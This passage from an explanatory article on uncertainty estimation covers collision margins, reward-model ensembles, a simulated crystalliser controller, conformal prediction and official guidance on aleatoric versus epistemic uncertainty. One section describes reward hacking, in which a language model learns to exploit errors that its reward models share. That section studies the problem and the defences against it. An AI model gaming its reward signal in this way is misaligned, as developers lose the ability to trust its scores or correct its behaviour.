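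A margin of one standard deviation is also small. If the forecast errors are Gaussian and equally large in every direction, a pedestrian's centre lies within one standard deviation of the prediction only 39 per cent of the time. An alternative planner limited the probability of collision with each pedestrian at each time step. Over twelve steps, the chance of hitting a given pedestrian could be up to twelve times that limit. It would be closer to the limit if one error persisted through all the steps, just as a shared error made a collision somewhere in the fleet less likely.

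### Reward models that make the same mistake

A reward model is a network trained on human preferences to score a language model's answers. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, but it may learn to exploit errors in the scoring, which researchers call reward hacking. One defence is to train several reward models and penalise answers on which they disagree.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because the members shared some errors. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds did better than those whose members differed only in the seed for preference fine-tuning.

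Suppose five reward models score a good answer 5, 5, 6, 7 and 7, and all five give a badly padded answer 8. Subtracting twice the standard deviation from each average leaves 4.2 for the good answer and 8 for the padded one, so the penalty widens the padded answer's lead from 2 points to 3.8. Training also pushes the language model toward answers with high scores and little disagreement, so an error the reward models share can be rare among ordinary answers but become common among the answers the language model learns to give.

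For this use, the ensemble's disagreement is a lower bound on epistemic uncertainty, as Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating it, and optimisation pushes the language model towards answers for which the bound is loosest. A Bayesian last layer on a single reward model would be at least as exposed to errors in the features, because all its candidate last layers use the same features. Fresh human judgements of the language model's current answers can reveal a shared error that would stay hidden if we only added reward models with the same flaw.

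### A crystalliser with a size limit

*Multi-stage model predictive control for slug flow crystallizers using uncertainty-aware surrogate models* (Johnson, de Vries and colleagues, 2025) applies a Bayesian last layer to a simulated chemical process. Crystals grow inside small volumes of liquid, separated by air, that move through a cooled tube. A controller is designed to produce many large crystals while keeping a measure of the largest ones below a limit. It plans with a fast neural network that imitates a detailed simulation.

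The researchers trained three kinds of network on 50,000 examples. The first predicted only the next state. The second had a Bayesian last layer, and the controller kept the prediction plus two standard deviations within the limit. The third used conformalised quantile regression, in which extra networks predict a lower and an upper bound, and a correction computed from held-out errors then shifts both. About 29 minutes into the test, the researchers cut the fraction of crystals entering the tube to a tenth, which made the crystal sizes much more variable.

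| | Plain network | Bayesian last layer | Conformalised quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage on ordinary test data | none | 96.0% | 95.1% |
| Time steps above the limit | 31% | 32% | 8% |
| Average relative excess | 3.7% | 2.4% | 1.0% |

The Bayesian last layer exceeded the limit as often as the plain network, though by less on average. Its intervals had the right coverage on ordinary test data, so that check did not reveal the problem. With 50,000 examples, the between-model variance was almost zero, and the model used one noise variance for all inputs, so its error bars stayed the same width when the process became more variable. The quantile networks had learned how the scatter depended on the conditions, so the controller left a larger margin after the change. The larger margin reduced production, and the plain network scored best on the production objective.

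The failure was in the part labelled aleatoric, and a last layer with noise that varies with the input might have avoided it. In a second study, the researchers trained 720 models on datasets of 24 sizes. The last layer gave clearly better control than the plain network but led to slightly more violations than the quantile method. They recommend the quantile method when data are plentiful and the process is variable. When data are scarce, they recommend the last layer because its error bars widen for inputs far from the training data. All the results come from simulation.

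### Covering the total error with conformal prediction

The correction from held-out errors is an example of conformal prediction, which turns the predictions of almost any model into intervals with a guaranteed coverage. Suppose an engineer has 99 recorded stops that the model did not train on. The engineer calculates the absolute error of the model's prediction for each stop and takes the 95th smallest, $q$. The interval for the next stop is the prediction plus or minus $q$. If the next stop comes from the same source as the 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank among all 100 errors, so the interval has at least a 95 per cent chance of containing the outcome.

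The conformal prediction guarantee requires neither a posterior nor a correct model. It also doesn't separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, so Jiménez and colleagues regard conformal prediction as a complement to estimates of epistemic uncertainty. Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, argue instead that conformal prediction basically models aleatoric uncertainty.

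The straight line fitted to noiseless stopping distances shows why Manchingal and colleagues' description is too narrow. With many held-out stops spread evenly between 0 and 30 miles per hour, the 95 per cent conformal interval is the line plus or minus 12.8 feet, and all of that width comes from the model's error. They have a better case for unfamiliar inputs, because held-out errors on dry roads don't show how large errors will be on icy ones, and the basic conformal interval has the same width everywhere.

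In the same example, the guarantee is also limited because the 95 per cent is an average over speeds, and the misses all occur near the ends of the range. At 30 miles per hour, the line is 15 feet too low, so the interval misses every time. It would miss for every vehicle in a fleet travelling at that speed, even though the guarantee holds.

The probly benchmark measured this gap between average coverage and coverage at each input, using datasets with several human labels per image. It tested four conformal methods that output a set of possible classes and aim for 90 per cent coverage. On images of mouse bones, average coverage was about 90 per cent for all four, but the sets contained at least 90 per cent of the human labels for only 74 to 79 per cent of the images. On a synthetic dataset, the range was 61 to 64 per cent. An engineer who needs a guarantee for high speeds or wet roads can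 calibrate on those conditions separately if there are enough recordings of them.

### The distinction in official guidance

Official documents on earthquakes and engineered safety margins discuss the distinction, though for physical hazards and engineering models rather than neural networks. A National Academies panel reviewed the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee's recommendations for estimating the probability of strong ground shaking. The panel concluded that classifying uncertainty as aleatory or epistemic is ambiguous unless one accepts that all uncertainty is fundamentally epistemic. Choosing a particular class of earthquake models makes the distinction more stable. But if the distinction will affect decisions, the panel wants analysts to explain that choice, because "alternative and equally valid choices would lead to different decisions".

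The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory discusses the distinction in a report on risk-informed safety margins. Conventional probabilistic risk assessment uses models with built-in randomness, such as the chance that a component fails, while the safety-margin approach relies mainly on deterministic physical models with uncertain inputs. The laboratory therefore warns that the usual classification may not carry over fully, and calls for a common understanding of uncertainty in the safety-margin approach. Both documents are close to the position of Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who argue that the label depends on whether the modeller sees a way to reduce the uncertainty.
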